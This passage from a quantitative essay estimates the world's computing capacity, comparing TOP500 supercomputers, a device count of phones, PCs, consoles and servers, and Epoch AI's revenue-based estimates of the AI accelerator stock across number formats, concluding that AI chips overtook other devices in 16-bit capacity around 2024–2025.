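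Growth slowed first among the smaller machines. HPCwire (2015) reported that the performance of the last system on the TOP500 list grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55% a year after that. Growth in the list's total performance slowed from June 2013. Erich Strohmaier, who helps compile the list, attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling (The Next Platform, 2019). Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so designers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without the chip getting hotter. According to slides from NLA Group, centers with steady budgets also began buying machines less often, which made each purchase larger and kept the total growing quickly for a few more years.

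These causes predate the large-scale sale of AI accelerators, so AI can't explain the 2013 break, but it may explain the slowdown in late 2026. TOP500 (2026) announced in November that only 27 systems were new, the fewest ever, and that the list's total performance had risen just 4.4% in half a year, to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) reported. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) relays TOP500's account that large cloud companies are buying up memory and other components. Half a year is weak evidence, though, because a few big machines dominate the total. A single new Chinese system, LineShine, supplied 2.2 of the 3.74 exaFLOP/s that the list gained in the first half of 2026. The list also had its fastest growth since 2014 in the two years to June 2026, well into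 the AI boom.

The list has further limits as a measure of world computing. Operators choose whether to submit results, and The Next Platform (2025) notes that China's national laboratories and an American center at the University of Illinois don't. Supercomputers were also a tiny share of installed capacity in 2007. The list also includes AI hardware, since 276 of the 500 systems in June 2026 used accelerators, many of them Nvidia's data-center chips. Its totals are measured speeds at 64-bit precision, so they can't be added directly to peak speeds at lower precision. On a related test that allows shorter number formats, El Capitan, the leading American machine, ran 9.6 times faster than on the standard test.

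### Cloud servers and national totals

Servers in commercial data centers are harder to count than supercomputers because their owners publish little about them. *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a late 2023 article in the newsletter The Chip Letter, assumed 30 million servers in public clouds, each performing 500 billion 64-bit operations per second, for a total of 15 exaFLOP/s. The article describes these inputs as "a wild guess". The assumed speed looks low for recent machines. A server processor with 32 cores running at 2.5 gigahertz, with each core completing 16 operations per cycle, peaks at 1.3 trillion operations per second, and many servers have two such processors. The estimate leaves out private data centers and all consumer devices.

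China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put national computing power at 197 exaFLOP/s in August 2023, second only to the United States, according to a Digitimes report that a reader quoted under the Chip Letter article. If the ranking uses the same measure for both countries, they had at least 394 exaFLOP/s together. Differences in coverage and number format can explain why this doesn't match The Chip Letter's numbers. The entire TOP500 list totaled 5.2 exaFLOP/s in June 2023, so the Chinese total must include far more than supercomputers, use shorter number formats, or both.

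The 197 exaFLOP/s can't be included in a world total because the quoted report gives neither the number format nor the types of machine. Comparing national totals across years is also risky, because a ministry may change the number format or begin to count a new class of data center. The 2022–2023 index by the market research firm IDC, the server maker IEIT Systems and Tsinghua University ranks the United States and China highest, but a ranking doesn't show how much computing the world has.

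### Counting devices at the end of 2025

The remaining option is a small version of Hilbert and López's method, which multiplies the number of devices in use by their typical performance. The count below uses peak 32-bit operations per second because makers of phones, consoles and graphics cards usually rate them that way. All its inputs are round assumptions, not survey results, and the ranges are deliberately wide. The numbers in use come mostly from multiplying annual sales by lifespan. For instance, manufacturers sell roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and a life of about four years gives about 5 billion in use.

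| Devices | Number in use | Peak speed per device (trillion FLOP/s) | Total (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5 billion (4–6 billion) | 0.5 (0.2–1) | 2,500 (800–6,000) |
| PCs, without separate graphics cards | 1.5 billion (1.2–1.6 billion) | 0.8 (0.4–1.5) | 1,200 (480–2,400) |
| Gaming graphics cards | 250 million (150–350 million) | 7 (5–10) | 1,750 (750–3,500) |
| Game consoles | 300 million (200–350 million) | 4 (3–5) | 1,200 (600–1,750) |
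| Servers, main processors only | 70 million (50–100 million) | 3 (1.5–5) | 210 (75–500) |
| Total | | | about 6,900 (2,700–14,000) |

Performance varies widely around the per-device averages. The fastest phones exceed 2 trillion FLOP/s, while cheap ones reach about a tenth of that. A PlayStation 5 peaks at about 10 trillion and Nintendo's original Switch at about 0.4 trillion. The smartphone row accounts for nearly half of the spread in the total, so better data on the average phone would narrow the range more than anything else.

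The count excludes AI accelerators and the small neural-network units inside phone and PC chips. It includes gaming cards because people buy them mainly for graphics, though some owners run AI models on them. It leaves out televisions, cars, microcontrollers and signal processors, as well as Bitcoin-mining machines, whose chips can do only one fixed calculation and no floating-point operations.

The total of about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is a little under twice the AI Impacts figure for early 2023, which covers a different set of devices and starts from revenue instead of unit numbers. Agreement within a factor of two is about as good as one could expect here. The comparison also helps catch gross errors, such as one in a 2021 reader comment on the AI Impacts page. The comment assumed 4 billion personal computers and phones and described their graphics as running at a few trillion operations per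 second, but it multiplied by 3 billion instead of 3 trillion and got 12 exaFLOP/s instead of 12,000.

Compared with the inventory's combined total of 1.96 × 10^20 for 2007, the count implies growth of 22% a year over 18 years (range 16–27%). This treats one instruction as one floating-point operation. If the inventory's conversion for graphics processors was ten times too high, the 2007 total falls to about 3 × 10^19 and the implied growth rises to 35% a year. Both rates are well below the historical 61% for general-purpose machines and 81% for the combined total.

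Game consoles give a rough check that doesn't depend on any 2007 figure or on MIPS. The PlayStation 5 of 2020 has 5.6 times the peak speed of the PlayStation 4 of 2013, an increase of 28% a year at a broadly similar price. Phone and PC sales have hardly grown since the mid-2010s, so the non-AI stock now grows mostly through faster devices, and a rate of 20–30% a year seems about right for the 2020s. Working back from the 2025 count at 28% a year gives about 6 × 10^20 for 2015, which is within AI Impacts' range even though that range relies on a doubtful price. The same method gives 8 × 10^19 for 2007, less than half of the inventory's combined total, and the true figure would be lower still because smartphones barely existed then. The apparent slowdown is therefore probably due in part to an overstated starting point, though some of it is real.

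The 61% rate is therefore a historical benchmark for comparison with AI compute, and it poorly describes how fast other computing capacity has grown recently. The table lists the estimates. The growth rates since 2007 in its last column again treat one instruction as one FLOP.

| Estimate | Date | Capacity (operations per second) | Unit and number format | Coverage | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
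| Naik, general-purpose | 2014 | 1–3 × 10^20 | Instructions | PCs, servers, phones, consoles | 47–75% since 2007 |
| Naik, everything | 2014 | 10^22–10^24 | FLOP/s, format not stated | All hardware | 75–240% since 2007 |
| AI Impacts, from spending | End of 2015 | 2 × 10^20–1.5 × 10^21 | FLOP/s, format not stated | All hardware | 0–25% since 2007 |
| AI Impacts, from the graphics market | Early 2023 | 4 × 10^21 (1.4–7.8 × 10^21) | FLOP/s, mostly 32-bit | Graphics processors and TPUs, including AI chips | 14–28% since 2007 |
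| Chinese ministry | August 2023 | 2 × 10^20 | FLOP/s, format not stated | China, types of machine not stated | – |
| The Chip Letter | Late 2023 | 1.5 × 10^19 | FLOP/s, 64-bit | Main processors in public clouds | – |
| Azhar and colleagues | 2023 | – | FLOP/s and instructions | PCs, mobile devices, servers | 60% since 1971 |
| TOP500 | June 2026 | 1.9 × 10^19 | FLOP/s, 64-bit, measured | 500 supercomputers, including AI chips | 42% since 2014 |
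| Device count | End of 2025 | 7 × 10^21 (2.7–14 × 10^21) | FLOP/s, 32-bit, peak | Phones, PCs, gaming cards, consoles, servers; no AI accelerators | 16–27% since 2007 |

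## Measuring the stock of AI accelerators

AI accelerators are easier to count than phones or PCs because a handful of companies design nearly all of them. Most of these companies publish their revenue but not the number of chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation for the five designers in the database and for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer.

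### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the revenue the company reports each quarter for data-center computing hardware. It removes a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by its estimated average price. In the twelve months to January 2024, Nvidia's computing revenue was $38.9 billion. If the H100 brought in about 80% of that, at an average price of about $30,700, Nvidia sold roughly a million H100s. The database shows 0.89 million for calendar 2023, which ended a month earlier, while sales were rising fast.

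These estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (H100 and H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model, which relies on prices reported in the press, gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so Huang's figures imply only about 8% more computing power than the model does.

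Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, the company that supplies them, and divides that by the price per chip. Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking equipment and chips for other customers, which Epoch AI subtracts first. It estimates the price per chip from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60% margin. The result is less reliable than the Nvidia estimate. For the v7, the newest TPU in the model, outside price estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000, and the model uses about $12,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

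Epoch AI first estimated cumulative deliveries of Amazon's Trainium2 chip at 2.5 million, partly by studying the data centers that use it. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Correcting the estimate removes about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of the world total. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses the higher figure, which is equivalent to about half a million H100s. Cambricon's 2025 sales were equivalent to only about 30,000.

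For a single chip model in a single quarter, Epoch AI's 90% intervals mostly span a factor of about two. Growth rates are more certain, because an error that stays the same every year cancels out. If the assumed prices were 20% too high throughout, the true stock would be 20% larger, but it would have grown just as fast. Errors that change over time affect the estimated growth rate, and they are most likely when one generation of chips replaces another, as Blackwell replaced Hopper in 2025.

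### Chips and H100-equivalents

Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, but using 16-bit speed instead would rarely change a chip's value in H100-equivalents. One exception is Google's older TPU v4, which peaks at 275 trillion operations per second in either format. It counts as 0.14 of an H100 at 8 bits and would count as 0.28 at 16 bits. Google received only about 260,000 of them in the period the database covers, so the switch would hardly change the total.

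Epoch AI reports that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. These chips happened to average about one H100 each, so their total computing power was also about 20 million H100-equivalents. This makes the two figures easy to confuse. Nvidia made roughly half of the chips but supplied about two thirds of the computing power.

The average performance per chip is rising quickly. In the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's table, Nvidia's AI chip sales rose from about 400,000 in the third quarter of 2023 to 1.03 million in the third quarter of 2025, and the combined computing power of the chips sold rose from 0.34 million to 2.37 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips sold and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so the computing power sold grew by a factor of 2.6 a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found the same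 two growth rates in the leading AI supercomputers.

However, much of the gain in performance per chip comes from using more silicon. A Blackwell package holds two dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), while an H100 has one. Nvidia's volume measured in dies grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year, and performance per die by a factor of only about 1.2. Growth in AI compute therefore depends on wafer supply much more than the count of packaged chips suggests.

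### The published totals and rates

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI's figure in May was about 20 million. Most of that increase did not happen between January and May, because the January data stopped partway through the last quarter of 2025, while the May figure covers the whole year.

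The published growth rates differ in what they measure as well as in the years they cover.

| Published | Coverage | What grows | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nvidia | Total computing power, since 2019 | 2.3 |
| January 2026 | All major designers | Quarterly sales, since 2022 | 3.3 (90% interval 2.7–4.1) |
| May 2026 | All major designers | Stock, during 2025 | 3 |
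| May 2026 | All major designers | Annual additions, 2025 against 2024 | 2.7 |
| October 2026 | All major designers | Quarterly additions, since 2024 | 2.5 |
| November 2026 | AI chips sold | 8-bit compute capacity, over one year | 2.6 |

The rate of 3.3 describes growth in quarterly additions to the stock, because it comes from a trend line through the quantities sold each quarter. It is often read as growth in the stock itself, and Epoch AI introduces it as growth in total available capacity. The rate also averages two very different periods, since Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 met the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT, and about 2.5 times a year from 2024.

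The quarterly table can be used to check the 3.3 figure. Fitting the same kind of trend to its complete quarters, from the second of 2022 to the third of 2025, gives about 3.3 for Nvidia alone and about 3.9 for all designers together. Part of the difference arises because the table includes Google only from the end of 2022 and AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from the start of 2024. Their earlier sales count as zero, so adding them looks like growth. Epoch AI considers this effect minimal because it estimates that the late additions made up under 10% of production at the start of 2024. In the January table, however, they account for about 25% of computing power in that quarter. If Amazon is excluded, AMD and Huawei still make up about 13%.

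Adding the last quarter of 2025, which the table covers only in part, lowers the rate for all designers to about 3.4. The published 3.3 may therefore be roughly right because two errors offset each other. Nvidia's sales since 2022 also grew about as fast as those of all designers combined. The gap between 2.3 for Nvidia and 3.3 for all designers therefore comes mostly from the earlier starting year and the use of total computing power instead of sales, and little from the other companies.

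### From slower additions to slower stock growth

If nobody retires any chips, the bookkeeping that ties additions to the stock also shows how quickly a slowdown in additions reaches the stock. Let *s* be the stock's growth factor this year and *g* the factor by which additions grow next year. This year's additions are a share 1 − 1/*s* of the stock at the end of the year, so

next year's stock factor = 1 + *g* × (1 − 1/*s*)

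In 2025 the stock tripled, so *s* is 3. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock grows by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × 2/3 = 2.67 in 2026, 2.56 in 2027 and 2.52 in 2028. The gap between the growth rates of the stock and of additions shrinks by more than half each year, but it closes only in the long run. The stock therefore kept growing faster than additions for some time after additions had slowed, and anyone who tracked only the stock would have noticed the slowdown late.

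The calendar-year totals from Epoch AI's January table show the same thing. The 2025 row uses the later total of 20 million because the January table stops before the end of that year.

| Year | Additions (million H100-equivalents) | Growth in additions | Stock at year end, counted from 2022 (million) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | – | 0.28 | – |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 4.6 | 1.57 | 5.6 |
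| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 13 | 2.5 | 20 | 2.9 |

The calculated growth in 2025 additions is slightly below the published factor of 2.7, probably because the total of 20 million is rounded and Epoch AI later revised the Amazon figures. Calendar-year totals also obscure changes in the pace of growth. Additions in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, which matches the reported sixfold growth, but the total for 2023 was only 4.6 times the total for 2022. The growth factor of 4.1 for 2024 instead overstates the pace, mainly because 2023 began slowly and partly because three designers entered the count that year.

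Epoch AI found some evidence of further deceleration in additions since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, by the end of its July quarter. Shipments can also vary widely from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models.

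These figures give two rough estimates of the stock in late 2026. Sales were about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If they then grew at 2.5 times a year, cumulative sales reached about 39 million by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI reports that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If the roughly 16 million sold by September 2025 grew at that rate, the total a year later was about 42 million. Both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement shows only that the published rates are consistent with each other.

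### Adding the chips sold before 2022

The January table omits chips sold before 2022, so its cumulative total starts from zero. That total was 8.6 times as large at the end of March 2023 as a year earlier, although quarterly sales grew only about 2.5 times over the same period. A fit to quarterly sales avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer it for the early years. Measuring the stock itself requires an estimate of the chips that existed before 2022.

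The older Nvidia record shows a cumulative total of about 6.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s in early 2020. Growth of 2.3 times a year for two more years brings the total to 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the record counts 16-bit operations, of which an H100 performs about 10^15 per second, Nvidia's stock at the start of 2022 was about 350,000 H100-equivalents. Google had used TPUs since 2015, and other designers had also sold some chips. Doubling the figure to 700,000 allows for these chips.

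The next table adds each of these amounts to the yearly totals above and recalculates the growth of the stock.

| Stock before 2022 (H100-equivalents) | Growth in 2023 | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Average per year, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 350,000 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 700,000 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Growth seems to have fallen steadily since 2023 if the older chips are left out, but with them included it rose until 2024 and then fell. The growth estimate for 2023 depends heavily on the assumed starting stock, while the one for 2025 hardly changes, because sales since 2022 are much larger than all earlier sales. In 2022, the stock including older chips grew by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8, close to the historical growth of general-purpose capacity. That is probably a slight underestimate, because the 2022 count leaves out Nvidia's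 January sales and most of Google's chips.

A larger base would also lower the recent growth rate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, started from 10 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2024, well above the 6.9 million in Epoch's table for that date. It projected that the stock would grow 2.25 times a year, with chips improving 1.35 times and production growing 1.65 times. If the 10 million figure was right, Epoch's additions for 2025 would have multiplied the stock by 2.3 instead of 2.9. That is close to the forecast of 2.25, so the two sources differ more in the size of the stock than in what was added to it.

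### Chips that are idle, retired or missing from the count

The delay between a chip's sale and its use affects growth in the running stock only if the delay changes, and it may be changing. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it spoke of weeks. If the average delay had shortened from two quarters to one during 2025, the running stock would have grown about 4.6 times that year. If it had lengthened from one quarter to two because data centers or power were not ready, the stock would have grown only about 2.5 times. These are extreme cases for a single year, but they show that growth in the running stock could speed up or slow down while sales stayed on trend. Epoch AI also warns that some shipped chips may never go into service.

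Retirements have had less effect on the stock so far. Epoch AI assumes that chips probably last three to six years. If, during 2025, owners had scrapped every chip sold in 2022, the stock would have been only 1.4% smaller. Even if they had also scrapped every chip sold in 2023, the stock would have grown about 2.7 times in 2025 instead of 2.9. That is unlikely, since many of those chips are H100s, which data centers still rent out.

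The count also leaves out some chip designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Groq. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's performance. Epoch AI believes that the missing designers together hold less than 10% of the world's stock, although it describes its research on most of them as limited. Leaving them out understates the total, but it doesn't affect the growth rate if their share is constant. If their share rose from 5% to 10% in one year, the true growth factor would be about 5% higher than the measured one.

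Peak arithmetic speed also leaves out how fast a chip can read its memory, which often matters more for running large models. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of shipped AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. The Inference Performance Index described in Epoch AI's *AI chips* also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Peak speed is still better for comparison with Hilbert and López, whose inventory rated processors and didn't total memory bandwidth, but it probably understates how much more useful the AI stock has become for running models.

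### The record before 2019

Too little data exists to estimate how fast the stock of AI accelerators grew from 2012 to 2018. The data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* begin in 2019 and cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity. Google built its TPUs for its own use and published no sales figures. The older record for Nvidia has no data from before 2017.

Extending the Nvidia trend back to 2012 gives an implausibly low total. If the stock had grown 2.3 times a year to reach the 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s recorded for early 2019, it would have been about 1.4 × 10^17 at the end of 2012. The supercomputer Titan, which opened that year, held 18,688 of Nvidia's K20X processors, with a combined peak of about 7 × 10^16 32-bit operations per second. That one machine would have held about half of all Nvidia's data-center computing power. The true total was almost certainly larger, so growth between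 2012 and 2019 was probably slower than 2.3 times a year.

The Titan supercomputer's owners bought it for scientific simulation. If the definition includes only chips built or mainly sold for neural networks, the AI stock in 2012 was close to zero, and growth since then could be almost any large number. A growth rate that starts in 2012 therefore depends mostly on which chips count as AI accelerators. Nvidia's total allows an estimate of growth from 2019, while the count covering all major designers allows one only from 2022.

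## Converting both series to one unit

Comparing the size of the AI stock with world computing capacity requires converting between H100-equivalents and MIPS. The result depends on how many floating-point operations one counts per instruction and which number format one uses for the AI chips, and either choice can change it more than tenfold. These choices affect levels and shares much more than growth rates.

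### Instructions and floating-point operations

A MIPS rating measures a computer's speed relative to the VAX-11/780, a 1977 minicomputer rated at 1 MIPS by convention. A computer that runs the Dhrystone test 100 times as fast is rated at 100 MIPS. Dhrystone contains no floating-point arithmetic, so a processor could gain floating-point speed without a change in its rating. Test scores also depend heavily on software. On Whetstone, a floating-point counterpart of Dhrystone, a 2007 PC processor scored 9.7 million instructions per second with interpreted BASIC and 2,403 million with compiled C.

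Peak FLOP/s is calculated from a chip's design rather than measured in a test. Design & Reuse's *Understanding Peak Floating-Point Performance Calculations* describes the usual method, which is to multiply the number of adders and multipliers on the chip by its clock speed. Intel's Core 2 Extreme X6800, a fast PC processor of 2006, has two cores that each complete eight 32-bit floating-point operations per cycle at 2.93 gigahertz, for a peak of 47 billion FLOP/s. It is rated at about 27,000 MIPS, so its peak is 1.7 operations per rated instruction. AMD's eight-core Ryzen 7 1800X of 2017 has a peak of 460 billion FLOP/s and a rating of about 300,000 MIPS, or 1.5 operations per instruction.

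One operation per instruction is therefore a tolerable approximation for the main processors of PCs, at least at 32 bits. The approximation is less accurate for chips with wider arithmetic units. On some server processors, a single instruction multiplies and adds 16 pairs of 32-bit numbers, performing 32 operations.

For graphics processors, the conversion is close to arbitrary. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, a gaming card from late 2006, has 128 arithmetic units that can each multiply and add once per cycle at 1.35 gigahertz, for a peak of 346 billion FLOP/s. Counting every operation as an instruction gives 346,000 MIPS, and counting each combined multiply-and-add as one instruction gives 173,000. But the card applies each instruction to 32 sets of numbers, so it issues only about 5.4 billion instructions per second, or 5,400 MIPS. All three figures are defensible, and the highest is 64 times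 the lowest. Hilbert and López had to choose such a figure for the graphics processors that dominate their 2007 total.

Even FLOP/s are not fully consistent between kinds of chips. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, counts a square root as 1 operation on a graphics processor and 15 on a PC processor, and an exponential as 1 and 20. Additions and multiplications count as one operation on both, and the more complex functions are rare enough that the project's two totals differ by only about a factor of two. Design & Reuse's definition of a FLOP is also narrower than current usage. It covers only additions and multiplications of 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, so the 8-bit operations behind the H100-equivalent would not qualify.

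Naik noted in his 2014 estimate that a rule for converting MIPS to FLOP/s still needed discussion. Counting one instruction as one operation works reasonably well for general-purpose capacity, which comes from main processors, but poorly for the application-specific sample.

### The H100 at 64, 32, 16 and 8 bits

Nvidia rates the H100 separately for its ordinary cores and for its Tensor Cores, which only multiply matrices. The table gives Nvidia's ratings for the SXM version, the faster of the common ones. The last column is the speed without sparsity multiplied by 20 million, the approximate number of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

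| Number format and unit | Rated speed with sparsity (trillion FLOP/s) | Without sparsity (trillion FLOP/s) | 20 million H100s, without sparsity (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, ordinary cores | – | 34 | 6.8 × 10^20 |
| 64-bit, Tensor Cores | – | 67 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | – | 67 | 1.3 × 10^21 |
| TF32, Tensor Cores | 989 | 495 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit, Tensor Cores | 1,979 | 990 | 2.0 × 10^22 |
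| 8-bit, Tensor Cores | 3,958 | 1,979 | 4.0 × 10^22 |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. If two of every four neighboring weights in a neural network are zero, the Tensor Cores can leave them out, and the rating includes the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Nvidia marks these ratings with an asterisk. Speeds are half as high without sparsity, according to the footnote reproduced in Manuals.plus' *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Few large models have zeros in this pattern, so the lower figures are right for a stock estimate.

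A TF32 number takes up 32 bits in memory, but the Tensor Cores use only 19 of them. It covers the same range as an ordinary 32-bit number but has about three significant decimal digits instead of seven. Nvidia describes this mode as single-precision matrix multiplication, and single precision normally means 32 bits. The H100 therefore appears to have two 32-bit speeds, 67 trillion and 989 trillion operations per second, which differ by a factor of 15.

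The number 1,979 causes a similar problem because it appears in two rows, as the 16-bit speed with sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses it as the H100's 8-bit speed. Anyone who multiplies 20 million H100-equivalents by 1,979 trillion and calls the result a 16-bit total gets twice the correct figure.

H100-equivalents convert well to 16-bit speed, but the 32-bit and 64-bit totals are upper estimates because most other AI chips are weaker than the H100 at these formats relative to their 8-bit speed. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, but its ordinary 32-bit speed is only about a fifth higher than an H100's. Nvidia made roughly 10 million of the world's AI chips. If these average 70 trillion 32-bit operations per second and other designers' chips add little, the stock has about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 32 bits instead of 1.3 × 10^21. AMD's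 MI300X is an exception, with 1.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed and 2.4 times its 32-bit speed, but AMD has sold few of them.

### Three projections to 2025

The AI stock can be compared with the historical inventory extrapolated to 2025. At 61% a year, general-purpose capacity would have grown from 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007 to the 3.4 × 10^22 calculated earlier. At 25% a year, the upper rate that AI Impacts derived for all hardware after 2007, it would have grown only 56-fold. The application-specific sample, at its historical 86% a year, would have grown about 71,000-fold from 1.9 × 10^20.

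| Projection from 2007 | Capacity in 2025 (operations per second) | AI stock at 16 bits, relative to the projection | AI stock at ordinary 32 bits (upper estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, 61% a year | 3.4 × 10^22 | 0.6 times | 1/25 |
| General-purpose, 25% a year | 3.6 × 10^20 | 56 times | 4 times |
| Application-specific, 86% a year | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1/680 | 1/10,000 |

With the same 16-bit figure for AI, the AI compute stock is close to the historical trend, more than fifty times above it, or hundreds of times below it.

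The application-specific projection isn't credible. Like the combined trend, it fails the gaming-card price test, with a cost of about $270 trillion. Even if the inventory's conversion for graphics processors was ten times too high, the cost would still be $27 trillion, which is many years of the world's spending on hardware.

The 61% projection for general-purpose machines can be checked by adding up the capacity of today's devices in MIPS, the unit the inventory uses. Below, the numbers of devices in use come from the earlier count, and the ratings are round assumptions about average machines, most of which are several years old.

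| Devices | Number in use | Rating per device (MIPS) | Total (instructions per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 50,000 | 2.5 × 10^20 |
| PCs | 1.5 billion | 150,000 | 2.3 × 10^20 |
| Servers | 70 million | 1,000,000 | 0.7 × 10^20 |
| Game consoles | 300 million | 100,000 | 0.3 × 10^20 |
| Total | | | 5.8 × 10^20 |

The total is about 90 times the 2007 figure, so it grew 28% a year. If the ratings are off by a factor of two in either direction, growth was between 24% and 33% a year. Projecting growth of 61% a year gives a total about 60 times too high. To reach that total, every phone and PC in use would need about 5 million MIPS, or 17 times the rating of the Ryzen 7 1800X.

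So the 25% projection is the credible one. It is somewhat low, but within a factor of two of the count. The finding that AI compute is "near the old trend" rests on comparing the AI stock with a level of ordinary computing that the world never reached. It also depends on the choice of 16 bits, because the AI stock would be slightly above the same line at 8 bits and far below it at 32.

The fifty-fold gap is also misleading, because it compares 16-bit matrix arithmetic with the instructions of main processors and leaves out the graphics units that do most of the floating-point work in phones, PCs and consoles. Counting those units, all non-AI devices together provide about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 32 bits. The AI stock provides about three times that at 16 bits.

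### AI's share of world capacity

At 32-bit precision, AI accelerators had 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2025, and the other devices had about 6.9 × 10^21. AI's share of the total was therefore 9–16%. The estimate for the other devices ranges widely, from 2.7 to 14 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so AI's share could be anywhere from 5% to 33%.

At 16 bits, the AI stock had about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The other devices are harder to rate because many phone and console graphics units run twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32, while older PC processors and many gaming cards gain nothing in their ordinary cores. AI's share was 74% if none of these devices gained speed and 59% if all of them doubled it. Uncertainty in the device count widens this range to 41–88%. Recent Nvidia gaming cards also have Tensor Cores, which reach about four times the card's 32-bit speed. Counting all gaming cards at that rate, and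 the remaining non-AI devices at double speed, lowers the central estimate to 53%.

AI accelerators thus supply either a small part of the world's computing capacity or most of it, depending on the numerical precision used to measure it. The 16-bit share is more relevant to who could run neural networks, because developers train and run large models mainly with 16 bits or fewer. The 32-bit share better indicates how much ordinary graphics or simulation work the AI stock could take over.

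The 16-bit share has changed quickly. The estimates below assume that AI chips sold before 2022 total 350,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents and that the other devices' capacity grew by 28% a year. The upper end of each range assumes that the other devices gain no speed from 16-bit arithmetic, and the lower end assumes that their speed doubles.

| End of year | AI stock at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | Other devices (FLOP/s) | AI's share |
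|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.8 × 10^21 | 3.3–6.6 × 10^21 | 11–20% |
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 4.2–8.4 × 10^21 | 20–33% |
| 2024 | 7.3 × 10^21 | 5.4–10.8 × 10^21 | 40–58% |
| 2025 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 6.9–13.8 × 10^21 | 59–74% |

On these assumptions, AI accelerators overtook all other computing devices combined in 16-bit capacity during 2024 or 2025. If the device count is wrong by a factor of two, the date could move by about a year either way, but the direction and speed of the change would be the same.

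AI's share might be lower at 8 bits, because the device count leaves out the neural-network units in phone and PC chips. Chipmakers usually rate these units in 8-bit operations, and the fastest phones now exceed 30 trillion per second. If the average phone in use could perform 5 trillion per second, the world's phones could perform 2.5 × 10^22 in total, compared with 4 × 10^22 for all AI accelerators. Nobody has published a count of these units, so any estimate of AI's 8-bit share would be mostly guesswork.

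### The Chip Letter's factor of 8

In late 2023, The Chip Letter compared that year's H100s with existing supercomputers and cloud servers. It used a reported forecast that Nvidia would ship 550,000 H100s in 2023 and assumed they were all the slower PCIe version, which runs at 26 trillion FLOP/s at 64-bit precision. Together they would provide about 14 exaFLOP/s. That was more than double the TOP500 list's 5.2 exaFLOP/s and at least half of the public cloud's capacity, which the article put at 25 exaFLOP/s or less, including up to 10 from older Nvidia GPUs.

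The supercomputer comparison uses measured speeds for the TOP500 but peak speeds for the H100s. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer on the list at the time, reached 1.2 exaFLOP/s in the TOP500's test, compared with a peak of almost 1.7. If the H100s fell short of their peak by the same proportion, they would still have delivered about 10 exaFLOP/s, or 1.9 times the whole list.

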